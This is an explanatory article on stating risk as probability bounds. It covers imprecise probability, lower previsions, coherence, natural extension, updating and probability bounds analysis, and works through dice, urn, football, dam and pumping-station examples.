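# Stating risk as probability bounds: the theory, its use in decisions, and its application to AI catastrophe estimates

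## What does it mean to give a probability as a bound?

A probability bound gives an upper limit, a lower limit or both for an event's probability, instead of a single number. Examples are "at most 5%" and "between 1% and 20%". Statisticians and philosophers call a probability imprecise when it is a range and precise when it is a single number. Food safety assessors and climate scientists already publish some conclusions as bounds.

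Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a six-sided die of which an observer has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. If the die is fair, the probability of rolling a star is 1/6 when the three unseen faces are all blank and 4/6 when they all have stars. From what the observer has seen, the probability can only be bounded as somewhere from 1/6 to 4/6.

### One price or two

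An event that will happen once or not at all has no long-run frequency, so many theorists treat its probability as a person's degree of belief and use bets to measure it. Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* traces the standard account to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. On this account, a person's degree of belief that a die will show a star is the one price at which she will either buy or sell a ticket that pays €1 if it does and nothing otherwise. A price of 33 cents means a probability of about 1/3, or odds of 2 to 1 against. Her prices for different tickets must also be coherent, which means that no opponent can combine bets at those prices to guarantee her a loss.

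The figure of 33 cents would come from a natural guess of 1/3, since one of the three visible faces has a star. That guess assumes that the hidden half of the die resembles the visible half, and she has no evidence that it does.

She can instead name two prices. She will buy the ticket for up to 1/6 of a euro, about 17 cents, because at that price she breaks even on average in the worst case. For the same reason, she will sell it for no less than 4/6 of a euro, about 67 cents. Between the two prices, she doesn't have to buy or sell. Her highest buying price is the lower probability of a star, and her lowest selling price is the upper probability.

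The two are linked. If she sells the star ticket for 67 cents, she ends up 67 cents ahead when no star appears and 33 cents behind when one does. If she instead buys a ticket on "no star" for 33 cents, she ends up in exactly the same position. A lowest selling price of 4/6 for "star" is therefore the same commitment as a highest buying price of 2/6 for "no star". For any event A:

upper probability of A = 1 − lower probability of not-A

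Mathematicians call this relation conjugacy. On the die, the two visible blanks are the evidence for both sides of the equation.

Each end of the range rests on separate evidence. Someone who has seen only the star can say "at least 1/6", and someone who has seen only the two blanks can say "at most 4/6". Each statement is a one-sided bound, equivalent to an interval whose other end is 0 or 1. Listeners can easily mistake a one-sided bound for an estimate. "At most 4/6" is also true of a die with one star or none, so a listener who takes it to mean "about 4/6" has added a claim the speaker didn't make. Someone who has seen no faces can give only the range from 0 to 1, which is called vacuous because it excludes nothing.

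The credal set is the set of all probability distributions compatible with the bounds. For the die, it includes the four distributions that correspond to one, two, three or four stars, and every weighted average of them, since someone might lean towards one possibility without being sure. The lower and upper probabilities of an event are the smallest and largest values that any distribution in the set assigns to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which every member has a complete and precise opinion.

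The set contains more information than the intervals. Suppose the observer will roll the same die twice. The probability of a star on both rolls lies between 1/36 and 16/36, and the probability of a star on the first roll lies between 6/36 and 24/36. Under every distribution in the set, two stars are less probable than a star on the first roll, but one could not infer this from the intervals alone because they overlap.

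### Three readings of the same interval

Two people can write down "between 1/6 and 4/6" and mean different things by it.

One possibility is that the observer has a precise degree of belief that nobody has fully elicited. Suppose an interviewer learns that she would buy at 17 cents and sell at 67, then runs out of time. Her real price might be 40 cents. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, calls this the "black box" reading, in which the distributions in the set are rival hypotheses about the one she actually holds. Miranda (2025), in *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions*, describes a similar "epistemic interpretation", in which the unknown number is a property of the experiment, not of anyone's beliefs. The die also fits this description, because it has a definite number of stars and so a definite chance of showing one.

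Levi himself was defending indeterminate belief. An observer with an indeterminate belief has thought the matter through and knows what she believes, but she has no single probability because she judges that the evidence would not warrant one. Several distributions are permissible for her at once. Levi kept the word "imprecise" for unfinished elicitation. The wider literature uses it for both cases, which is convenient but obscures the difference between them.

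The difference affects what she may choose. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, uses a pair of bets that can be adapted to the die. One bet wins $55 on a star and loses $45 otherwise; the other wins $55 on no star and loses $45 on a star. If she has a precise degree of belief x in a star, the bet on a star is worth 100x − 45 dollars to her and the bet against it is worth 55 − 100x. If she reasonably turns down the bet on a star, x is at most 0.45, and the bet against it is then worth at least $10. So she cannot reasonably decline both, even if they are offered on separate occasions. If her belief is indeterminate, she can decline both, because the bet on a star is bad if the probability is 1/6, the bet against it is bad if the probability is 4/6, and she has ruled out neither number. One of the main disputes about the theory is whether this freedom is a merit or a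 defect.

The remaining interpretation treats the set as a sensitivity test rather than as anyone's beliefs. An analyst starts from a working figure and asks how far the conclusion moves if the figure is somewhat wrong. Miranda gives a standard method, the contamination model, which keeps a share 1 − δ of the original distribution and lets the remaining share δ be any distribution. Suppose the working probability of a star is 1/3. If δ is one tenth, the probability ranges from 0.30 to 0.40. If δ is one half, it ranges from 1/6 to 4/6, the same bounds as before, as expected with half of the faces hidden. The width of the interval therefore depends on the analyst's choice of δ. Without a reason for that choice, the interval is not yet a claim about how probable the event is.

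### Chance and ignorance

Risk analysts distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance variation, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Lohn's die has both. Which face lands upward is a matter of chance. What is on the three hidden faces is a matter of ignorance, and the observer could cure it by turning the die over. If she looks at one more face and finds a blank, the range shrinks to 1/6–3/6; if she finds a star, it becomes 2/6–4/6. Once she has seen all six faces the two ends meet, and she has a precise probability. She still does not know how the next roll will come out. (Lohn labels the original two ends the "belief" and "plausibility" of a star, terms from a neighbouring theory of evidence in which they do not always work as bounds on a probability.)

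### What a probability bound is not

A probability bound differs from a confidence interval. Suppose the observer rolls the die 100 times and gets 30 stars. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.39 for the chance of a star. The 95% means that if many people repeated the experiment and applied the formula, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true chance. The range from 1/6 to 4/6 has no such error rate, because the chance cannot lie outside it if the die is fair and she saw the three faces correctly. The formula also accounts only for sampling error, so her confidence interval would be just as narrow if she had rolled the die on a tilted table.

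**Distributions over probabilities.** Ignorance about the hidden faces might seem to call for a second layer of probability. Let the observer give equal weight to the four possible dice. Her probability for a star on the next roll is then the weighted average:

¼ × (1/6 + 2/6 + 3/6 + 4/6) = 5/12

Averaging over the second layer gives a precise probability of about 0.42. She will buy the ticket below 42 cents and sell it above, exactly as she would for a twelve-sided die that she can see has five stars. For a one-off event, only the mean of the second layer affects what she should pay. A credal set has no weights to average with, so its bounds stay at 1/6 and 4/6. The spread of the second layer does matter when there is more than one roll. With equal weights, the probability of stars on two rolls running is 5/24, or about 0.21, whereas two independent events with probability 5/12 each would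 give about 0.17. Someone could invent a decision rule that uses the second layer without averaging, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this would depart from the orthodox theory as much as credal sets do.

**The spread of expert answers.** Three colleagues who have seen the same three faces might answer 0.30, 0.33 and 0.42. Their answers span much less than the range those faces allow, 1/6 to 4/6, because they all guess that hidden faces resemble visible ones. Experts can agree when none of them knows much, and they can disagree about a question that good evidence would settle. A set of probabilities may still be worth using to record a group's disagreement, because averaging can lose something the members agree on. Suppose one colleague puts the chance of a star at 1/3 and another at 2/3, and both regard two rolls as independent. Averaging their probabilities gives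 1/2 for a star on each roll but 5/18 for stars on both, where independence requires 1/4.

Verbal terms such as "unlikely" and "a real possibility" have no fixed limits unless someone publishes a scale for them. A probability bound has definite limits even when it is very wide, so an opponent can check whether a given number falls inside it.

### Why anyone would want a range

Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist, supplied the best-known example. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue and yellow in an unknown mixture. Someone draws one marble, and the bets pay as follows:

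| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: on red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| II: on blue | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| III: against blue | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| IV: against red | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No precise probabilities fit both preferences. The first requires red to be more probable than blue. The second requires blue and yellow together to be more probable than red and yellow together, which makes blue more probable than red. The pattern is easy to understand with ranges. Red has probability 1/3, blue has a probability anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and both times people pick the bet whose probability they know. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes this behaviour as deliberate and orderly, and argues that no probabilities can be inferred from it even approximately.

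The urn example proves less than its fame suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which the pattern was rarer than researchers had assumed, and a rival explanation, that people suspect whoever offers the bet has an advantage. The example also supports only the indeterminate reading, because the two preferences would still contradict each other if a person had a single precise belief that was hidden.

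An example with two coins supports using ranges, regardless of which bets people prefer. One coin has come up heads in about 500 of 1,000 tosses, while the other has never been tossed and may be biased to any degree in either direction. Someone who uses precise probabilities will normally give heads a probability of 1/2 for both coins, based on plenty of evidence for the first and a lack of evidence for the second. Someone who uses ranges can give 1/2, or very nearly, for the tested coin and 0 to 1 for the untested one.

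Defenders of precise probabilities have a good reply, which is that new evidence changes the two coins' probabilities by different amounts. On a standard model that starts with every bias equally probable, one further head moves the probability of heads from 0.5 to about 0.5005 for the tested coin and from 0.5 to 0.67 for the untested coin. A precise believer therefore does represent the extra evidence about the tested coin, but she cannot use it to justify a preference for betting on that coin at the next toss. The width of an interval does not reliably measure the amount of evidence either. If one witness swears that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable witness swears that it favours tails, there is plenty of evidence, but the range remains wide.

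### A short history

The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921) that many probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs cannot even be ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* traces the idea from Keynes to the statistician I. J. Good, the source of the black box metaphor, who held that most subjective probabilities can only be placed within an interval. In 1961 the statistician C. A. B. Smith split de Finetti's single price into a buying price and a selling price, and Peter Williams did the same independently in the mid-1970s. From 1974 onwards, Levi treated the set of distributions itself as the state of belief. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) combined these ideas, established "imprecise probability" as the common name, and based the general theory on prices for gambles,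 which are uncertain rewards of any size. The €1 ticket on a star is the simplest kind of gamble.

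## When are stated bounds consistent, and what else do they imply?

Suppose a forecaster gives lower probabilities of 0.2 for a win, 0.3 for a draw and 0.1 for a loss in the home team's next football match. Walley's 1991 theory of lower previsions treats each number as a commitment to bet, so we can calculate whether the numbers contradict each other and what they imply about questions she wasn't asked.

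### Prices for gambles

A gamble assigns a reward, possibly a negative one, to every outcome. For example, a ticket that pays €1 for each league point the home team earns pays €3 for a win, €1 for a draw and nothing for a loss. The forecaster's lower prevision for a gamble f, written L(f), is the highest price at which she would buy it, and her upper prevision, U(f), is the lowest price at which she would sell it. If f pays €1 when an event occurs and nothing otherwise, L(f) and U(f) are the event's lower and upper probabilities.

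Conjugacy extends from events to every gamble, because selling f for €2 changes her wealth in the same way as "buying" −f for −€2. The theory therefore needs only lower previsions:

U(f) = −L(−f)

Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, adds two qualifications. First, L(f) is a limit, so the person will buy f at any price below it but may or may not buy at L(f) itself. Second, the rewards must come in units for which twice as much is twice as good. Money meets this condition only when the stakes are small compared with a person's wealth, so Miranda's running example is a game-show contestant who has already won €50,000.

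De Finetti's single price requires that L(f) = U(f). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, he in effect assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. Avoiding a sure loss doesn't require this assumption. His argument constrains single prices once someone has announced them, but it gives her no reason to announce them. Miranda separates internal rationality (whether judgements fit each other) from external rationality (whether they fit the evidence), and external rationality motivates having two prices.

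### Avoiding sure loss

The forecaster will pay 20 cents for a ticket that pays €1 on a win, 30 cents for one on a draw and 10 cents for one on a loss. Together the tickets cost 60 cents and pay €1 whatever the result, so she cannot lose money by buying all three. If her lower probabilities were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the tickets would cost €1.10 and still pay €1, so she would lose 10 cents for certain.

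Lower previsions avoid sure loss if no combination of purchases at the stated prices leaves the buyer worse off in every outcome. In symbols, for any gambles f₁, …, fₙ that she has priced and any quantities λ₁, …, λₙ that are zero or more:

max over outcomes ω of Σ λᵢ [fᵢ(ω) − L(fᵢ)] ≥ 0

If exactly one of a list of outcomes must happen, bounds on their probabilities can be tested quickly for consistency. The lower probabilities must add up to at most 1, the upper probabilities must add up to at least 1, and no lower probability may exceed its upper probability. The check on the upper probabilities is easy to forget. Someone who says "at most 30%" about each of a win, a draw and a loss will sell a ticket on each outcome for 30 cents. If each ticket pays €1 when its outcome happens, the seller collects 90 cents and has to pay out €1.

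Checking gambles with many different payoffs requires a computer. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2018), in *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss*, set the check up as a linear programme, which minimises or maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. In effect, an opponent chooses the quantities λᵢ to make the buyer's best outcome as bad as possible. The optimum is zero if she avoids sure loss. Otherwise it is minus infinity, because an opponent who can win 10 cents for certain can multiply the stakes without limit. An algorithm can therefore stop as soon as it finds a negative value.

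Every linear programme has a related programme called its dual. Here, solving the dual means finding a single probability distribution under which every gamble's expected value is at least its buying price. Such a distribution exists exactly when the prices avoid sure loss. For the lower bounds 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, the distribution (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) meets this condition. For 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, no distribution does, because the three probabilities would add up to at least 1.1. Those bounds must be lowered by a total of at least 0.1 to avoid sure loss, but the theory doesn't determine which ones to lower.

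### Coherence

Now the forecaster adds that the probability of a win is at most 0.7. Her statements still avoid sure loss, because the probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) satisfy all of them. But her lower probabilities for a draw and a loss already imply a tighter upper probability of 0.6 for a win. They commit her to buying the draw and loss tickets for 40 cents together, which by conjugacy is the same commitment as selling a win ticket for 60 cents.

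Coherence rules out this kind of slack. A lower prevision is coherent if no combination of purchases she already accepts commits her to paying more for a gamble than the price she has stated for it. When she has priced every gamble, coherence is equivalent to three axioms:

1. L(f) ≥ the smallest payoff of f
2. L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g)
3. L(λf) = λL(f) for every λ > 0

Someone who will pay at most 50 cents for a ticket that is certain to pay at least €1 breaks axiom 1. She isn't in danger of losing money, which is why *Convex Imprecise Previsions* describes avoiding sure loss as too weak a condition. She could even meet that condition while giving "win or draw" a smaller lower probability than "win".

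Axiom 2, superadditivity, allows probabilities to be imprecise. The forecaster will pay 20 cents for a ticket on a win and 40 cents for a ticket on "no win", but the two together are worth €1, because one of them must pay out. If axiom 2 required equality, her probabilities would have to be precise. Axiom 3 depends on the assumption about units of reward. A person who would pay 20 cents for a chance of €1 could reasonably refuse to pay €200,000 for the same chance of €1 million.

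Coherence is a weak requirement. The vacuous lower prevision, which assigns every gamble its smallest payoff, is coherent, and so is every precise probability distribution, however poorly founded. Miranda reports that Walley himself thought coherence might be too weak to characterise rational judgement fully.

### Natural extension

The forecaster has said nothing about the ticket that pays €1 per league point, but she will buy three win tickets at 20 cents each and one draw ticket at 30 cents, which together pay the same as the points ticket. She is therefore committed to paying 90 cents for the points ticket. She is not committed to paying more, because she hasn't ruled out the distribution (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), under which the ticket is worth 90 cents on average. The same reasoning gives a selling price of €2.10, so the expected number of points lies between 0.9 and 2.1.

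The natural extension is the lower prevision that results from reasoning in this way about every gamble. As a linear programme, it is:

maximise α
subject to f(ω) − α ≥ Σ λᵢ [fᵢ(ω) − L(fᵢ)] for every outcome ω, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

The constraint requires that buying f for α is never worse than some bundle of purchases she already accepts. The dual searches through probability distributions p instead of bundles:

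minimise Σ p(ω) f(ω)
subject to Σ p(ω) fᵢ(ω) ≥ L(fᵢ) for every i, with every p(ω) ≥ 0 and Σ p(ω) = 1

Both give 90 cents for the points ticket.

The new gamble can pay more than the bundle in some outcomes, as long as it never pays less. Miranda's contestant draws a ball from an urn and will pay €4,000 for a prize worth nothing if the ball is green, €5,000 if it is red and €9,000 if it is black. The host then offers another prize, worth €2,000, €3,000 and €4,000 respectively. A fifth of the original prize would cost him €800 and leave him €800 down on green, €200 up on red and €1,000 up on black. Buying the new prize for €2,800 would leave him €800 down, €200 up and €1,200 up, which is never worse. He should therefore be willing to pay €2,800, and Miranda's calculation shows that his stated prices don't commit him to paying more.

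Natural extension is the most cautious inference. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) describes it as the smallest coherent lower prevision that extends the stated prices, so any other coherent extension adds claims the assessor didn't make. It also tightens stated bounds that are too loose, and would replace the forecaster's 0.7 with 0.6.

Natural extension cannot correct prices that lead to a sure loss. Someone with lower probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 will buy 10,000 sets of the three tickets and lose €1,000 for certain, so she should be just as willing to pay €1,000 for a blank piece of paper. The same argument works for any sum, so the linear programme has no maximum. *Weakly Consistent Extensions of Lower Previsions* (2018) shows in general that the natural extension is finite for every gamble exactly when the stated prices avoid sure loss. Similarly, in logic, anything follows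 from contradictory premises.

### The envelope theorem

By the envelope theorem, a lower prevision L is coherent if and only if there is a credal set (a set of probability distributions) such that, for every f, the price L(f) is the lowest expected value of f under any distribution in the set. L is then called the lower envelope of the set.

A lower envelope satisfies the three axioms. An expected payoff cannot be below the smallest possible payoff, and doubling a gamble doubles its expected value under every distribution. The distribution that gives f its lowest expected value need not do the same for g, so the lowest expected value of f + g is at least the sum of the lowest expected values of f and g. Conversely, coherent prices form a lower envelope, because natural extension leaves them unchanged and the dual programme expresses each of them as a minimum over the distributions that satisfy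 the bounds.

For the forecaster's match, those distributions form a triangle with three corners:

| Corner | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All spare probability on a win | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| All spare probability on a draw | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| All spare probability on a loss | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Expected values reach their minimum and maximum at corners, so these three distributions are enough to find the lowest and highest expected value of any gamble on the match. The largest number in each column is that outcome's upper probability: 0.6 for a win, 0.7 for a draw and 0.5 for a loss.

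The theorem plays the same role here as de Finetti's argument does for precise probabilities, but with weaker premises, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Its conclusion is also weaker, because de Finetti's single prices pick out one distribution, whereas several sets can match the same buying prices. For example, a set containing only the triangle's three corners gives the same prices as the whole triangle. Walley (1999) argues in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* that the choice between such sets makes no practical difference as long as the set is used alone.

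### Updating on evidence

Suppose the forecaster hears that the home team did not lose. Under the generalised Bayes rule, she applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the credal set and takes the lowest and highest results. The three corners give win probabilities of 0.6/0.9, 0.2/0.9 and 0.2/0.5, so her range for a win moves from 0.2–0.6 to about 0.22–0.67.

The rule also has a betting form. Imagine a win ticket with a price of μ that the seller refunds if the team loses. The updated lower probability is the value of μ at which this refundable purchase only just remains acceptable. For a gamble f and evidence B, where B counts as 1 if the evidence occurs and 0 if it doesn't, μ = L(f | B) is the solution of:

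L(B × [f − μ]) = 0

For the match, the purchase yields 1 − μ on a win, −μ on a draw and 0 on a loss. Its worst expected value is 0.2 − 0.9μ, which is zero when μ is 2/9, or about 0.22.

Wheeler cautions that a price for a refundable bet is a commitment made today. The theory permits, but does not require, adopting it as one's new price after the evidence arrives. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) describes the generalised Bayes rule as one of the most widely used ways to update lower and upper probabilities, but the rule can widen a range whichever way the evidence turns out, which is called dilation.

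The equation for μ has exactly one solution if the lower probability of the evidence is above zero, but may have more than one if that lower probability is zero. Lower probabilities of zero are common, because they mean only that nothing so far supports the event. In Walley's example, someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second result may depend on the first in any way. The person might, for instance, place the coin by hand to match the first result or show the opposite. The probability that the two results match therefore ranges from 0 to 1. Given a match, the generalised Bayes rule requires only that the lower probability of two heads is no more than 1/2, and every value of that lower probability from 0 to 1/2 is coherent with the original judgements.

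Natural extension gives the most cautious answer, the vacuous range from 0 to 1. The main alternative, regular extension, discards the distributions that gave the evidence probability zero and applies Bayes' rule to the rest. In the coin example, all the remaining distributions give exactly 1/2.

There is a good argument for discarding distributions that gave zero probability to something that has now happened. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) suggests that they must have been at least partly wrong. The more cautious rule, natural extension, can also be useless in practice. According to *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, it would produce completely vacuous conclusions in Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, one of the field's more successful methods. Regular extension, which discards these distributions, gives tighter answers but requires more than coherence.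 *Updating with incomplete observations* (2014) characterises it as the most cautious coherent update that also meets an additional regularity condition. Its cut-off is also abrupt, since a distribution that gave the evidence one chance in a billion stays in the set.

### What a lone bound implies

Suppose an engineer says only that the probability of a dam failing this year is at most 5%. Her statement is coherent without a lower bound or a best guess. She will sell a ticket that pays €1 if the dam fails for 5 cents, or equivalently buy a ticket that pays €1 if it doesn't fail for 95 cents. Her credal set contains every distribution that gives failure a probability of 5% or less.

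The statement is also complete, in the sense that natural extension gives a price for every other gamble without further input. If a gamble pays at least a when the dam holds and at least b when it fails, and these are its smallest payoffs in each case, then:

L(f) = 0.95a + 0.05 × min(a, b)

If failure would cost €100 million and the dam costs nothing otherwise, the expected cost is at most €5 million. Without a ceiling on the damage, a 5% chance would put no limit on the expected cost. The engineer's bound also applies to any event that requires the dam to fail, such as a failure at night, but not to flooding in the valley, which could have other causes. The bound doesn't support comparisons either, so if she says "at most 3%" about a second dam, she hasn't said that the second dam is safer.

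A bound on an event can become uninformative when new evidence arrives, unless the assessor has also said something about that evidence. Suppose the engineer said nothing about rain, and then heavy rain falls. Her credal set includes distributions in which the dam fails only in heavy rain and always fails when it occurs, as well as distributions in which it never fails in heavy rain. Her updated range is therefore 0 to 1, even under regular extension. If she had also said that heavy rain was at least 50% probable, the probability of failure given heavy rain could be no more than 0.05/0.5, or 10%.

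### What bounds on events leave out

Precise probabilities for every event determine the expected value of every gamble, but lower and upper probabilities don't. An assessor who reports only bounds on events may therefore leave out something she knows.

In another football example, from Walley, a fan judges that the home team is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. These judgements imply ranges of 1/3 to 1/2 for a win, 1/4 to 1/2 for a draw and 0 to 1/3 for a loss. If he publishes only the ranges, his readers cannot rule out probabilities of 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss, although he judged a win at least as probable as a draw.

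Losing this information affects both bets and updating. A gamble that pays €1 if the team wins and loses €1 if it draws has a lowest expected value of zero under the fan's judgements, but −1/6 of a euro under the ranges. If he learns that the team did not lose, the lower probability of a win is 1/2 under his judgements, but only 2/5 under the ranges.

Lower previsions can express the missing judgement as a price. Someone who judges a win at least as probable as a draw will swap a ticket on a draw for a ticket on a win, so L(win − draw) ≥ 0. Wheeler lists other judgements that need this treatment, including "twice as probable as" and comparisons that hold only if some further event occurs. An assessor who believes such a comparison should state it alongside her bounds.

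Event bounds can also be adequate before an update and inadequate afterwards. In Walley's coin example, the initial bounds identify the credal set exactly. Suppose one then learns that at least one toss came up heads. Every updated distribution gives heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads the same probability. But the updated event bounds are 0 to 1 for two heads and 0 to 1/2 for each mixed result, so they also allow one mixed result to have probability 1/2 while the other has probability 0.

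Analysts can lose further information when they use a formula to convert event bounds into expected values. The usual shortcut for the lower expectation of a count, a case of the Choquet integral, adds the lower probability of at least one, the lower probability of at least two, and so on. For the number of heads in the two tosses, this gives a lower expectation of 1/2 + 0 = 0.5, and the same sum with upper probabilities gives an upper expectation of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. The correct expectation is exactly 1, since each toss is fair.

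Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, state the general result. The shortcut never overstates the lower expectation, and it is exact if the lower probabilities are 2-monotone, meaning that for all events A and B:

L(A or B) + L(A and B) ≥ L(A) + L(B)

Every coherent lower probability on only three outcomes passes this test, so the shortcut works for the forecaster's match. It gives 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9 expected points, the same as natural extension. Walley found that most of the coherent lower probabilities he met in applications were not 2-monotone, and for those the linear programme is the safer method.

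## How are probability bounds carried through a calculation?

Analysts calculate most risk estimates from other estimates. The risk that a pumping station floods, for example, may depend on the chance of a power cut, the chance that a generator fails and the time a crew needs for repairs. When the inputs are known only as bounds, natural extension gives the most cautious bounds on the result, but the linear programme it requires grows quickly with the number of inputs. Engineers therefore use a collection of shortcuts called probability bounds analysis. *Verified computation with probabilities*, by Ferson and Siegrist, presents it as a practical way to compute with imprecise probabilities.

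### Combining events

*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of an explosion that requires both a flammable vapour and a spark. Suppose the probability of the vapour is 0.29 and the probability of the spark is 0.22. If the events are independent, the probability of both is 0.29 × 0.22, or about 0.064. But they may not be independent. A faulty motor could cause both a leak and a spark, while a fan that gives off sparks could also clear the vapour.

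Without any information about dependence, the probability of both events is at most 0.22, because "both" cannot happen more often than the spark does. It may be as low as zero, because 0.29 and 0.22 add up to less than 1, which leaves room for the events never to coincide. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 would add up to 1.5, so those events would have to coincide with a probability of at least 0.5. For any probabilities a and b:

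max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

Since P(A or B) equals a + b − P(A and B), it follows that:

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b)

These are the Fréchet bounds, which Maurice Fréchet published in 1935. Without information about dependence, no narrower bounds are valid. If a and b are intervals, the analyst puts their lower ends into the left-hand side and their upper ends into the right-hand side.

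The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is called the union bound, and it follows from applying the "or" formula repeatedly. The European Food Safety Authority uses it to combine judgements. When the events are rare, the bound is only slightly higher than the probability if they were independent. For example, if ten parts each have a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most 1% however the failures depend on each other, and just under 1% if they are independent.

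Dependence matters far more when every part must fail. The chance that all ten fail together is one in 10³⁰ if they are independent, but it could be as high as 0.1% if they are not. A safety case that relies on several safeguards not all failing at once therefore depends heavily on assuming they are independent.

### A three-step chain

Suppose that the pumping station floods in a storm only if the mains power fails, the backup generator fails and the repair crew arrives too late. An engineer puts the probabilities of these steps at 0.1–0.3, 0.2–0.5 and 0.05–0.2. The probability of a flood depends on what else she knows:

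| Knowledge about dependence | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| The steps are independent | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001 | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03 |
| Earlier failures never make later ones less probable | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| None | 0 | 0.2 |

The upper bound of 0.2 is the smallest of the three upper ends. The flood probability reaches it if the crew is late in 20% of storms and both power supplies fail in all of those storms. A fourth safeguard would reduce the bound only if its chance of failing was below 0.2.

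Such strong dependence does occur. Ferson and Siegrist mention the backup generators in New Orleans and at Fukushima, which stood side by side at each site, so one flood could disable them all. Ferson and colleagues say that failures with a common cause often outweigh random hardware failures in engineering practice.

The engineer can multiply without assuming independence if each figure is conditional on the earlier steps. The second figure must then be the probability that the generator fails in a storm that has already cut the mains power, and the third must be the probability that the crew is late when both supplies have failed. The calculation uses an identity that holds under any dependence:

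P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If 0.2–0.5 and 0.05–0.2 are conditional probabilities in this sense, the flood probability is between 0.001 and 0.03. Evidence for the conditional figures is hard to find, because generator tests on dry days don't show how often the generator fails in a storm that has cut the mains. An engineer who uses the test results anyway is implicitly assuming independence.

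### Probability boxes

The engineer also wants to know how many days the station will be out of use after a flood. The cumulative distribution function F(x) gives the probability that an uncertain quantity X is x or less. A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of functions that bound F at every x:

L(X ≤ x) ≤ F(x) ≤ U(X ≤ x)

L(x) and U(x) are the lower and upper bounds on the probability that a quantity is at most x, and neither may decrease as x increases. Together they form a probability box, or p-box. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) describes many ways to build one from partial knowledge.

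One way is to combine a known type of distribution with uncertain parameters. Suppose the engineer is confident that outage length is uniformly distributed, so every length between a minimum and a maximum is equally likely. But she knows only that the minimum is between 0 and 10 days and the maximum is between 30 and 40.

Her p-box is a parallelogram on a graph with days along the bottom and cumulative probability up the side. The left edge rises in a straight line from 0 at 0 days to 1 at 30 days, and the right edge from 0 at 10 days to 1 at 40 days. A vertical line at 20 days crosses the right edge at 1/3 and the left edge at 2/3, so the probability of an outage of 20 days or less is between 1/3 and 2/3. A horizontal line at a probability of 1/2 crosses the edges at 15 and 25 days, so the median outage is between 15 and 25 days.

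If the engineer knows only that an outage lasts between 0 and 40 days, the p-box is a rectangle. Its left edge jumps from 0 to 1 at 0 days, and its right edge does the same at 40 days.

Suppose she also knows that the mean outage is 10 days. The probability of an outage longer than 20 days is then at most 1/2, because otherwise those outages alone would contribute more than 10 days to the mean. Short outages are limited too, since long ones must balance them and none can exceed 40 days. At most 5/6 of outages can last 4 days or less, which would require the remaining 1/6 to last the full 40 days. For a minimum m, a maximum M and a mean μ, the general bounds are:

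P(X ≤ x) ≤ (M − μ) / (M − x) when x is below μ
P(X ≤ x) ≥ (x − μ) / (x − m) when x is above μ

The other bound is 0 below the mean and 1 above it.

A p-box can also come from data. Ferson and colleagues use 15 measurements between 3 and 38, which could be the lengths of past outages in days. Ten of them are 20 or less, so the sample proportion at 20 days is 0.67. A 95% Kolmogorov-Smirnov band adds and subtracts the same margin at every point. For 15 measurements the margin is 0.338, so the band at 20 days runs from 0.33 to 1. The method requires independent measurements from a single distribution but assumes nothing about its shape.

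These four kinds of information give quite different answers about the chance of an outage longer than 20 days:

| Information | Probability of more than 20 days |
|---|---|
| Range of 0 to 40 days | 0 to 1 |
| The same range and a mean of 10 days | 0 to 0.5 |
| Uniform, minimum 0–10 days, maximum 30–40 days | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 15 measurements with a 95% band | 0 to 0.67 |

However long an outage the engineer considers, the band from the data allows up to 34% of outages to be longer, so she has to set a maximum from other knowledge. With a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 40 days, the band limits the mean outage to between 9 and 29 days. Raising the maximum to 80 days raises the upper limit on the mean to 42 days.

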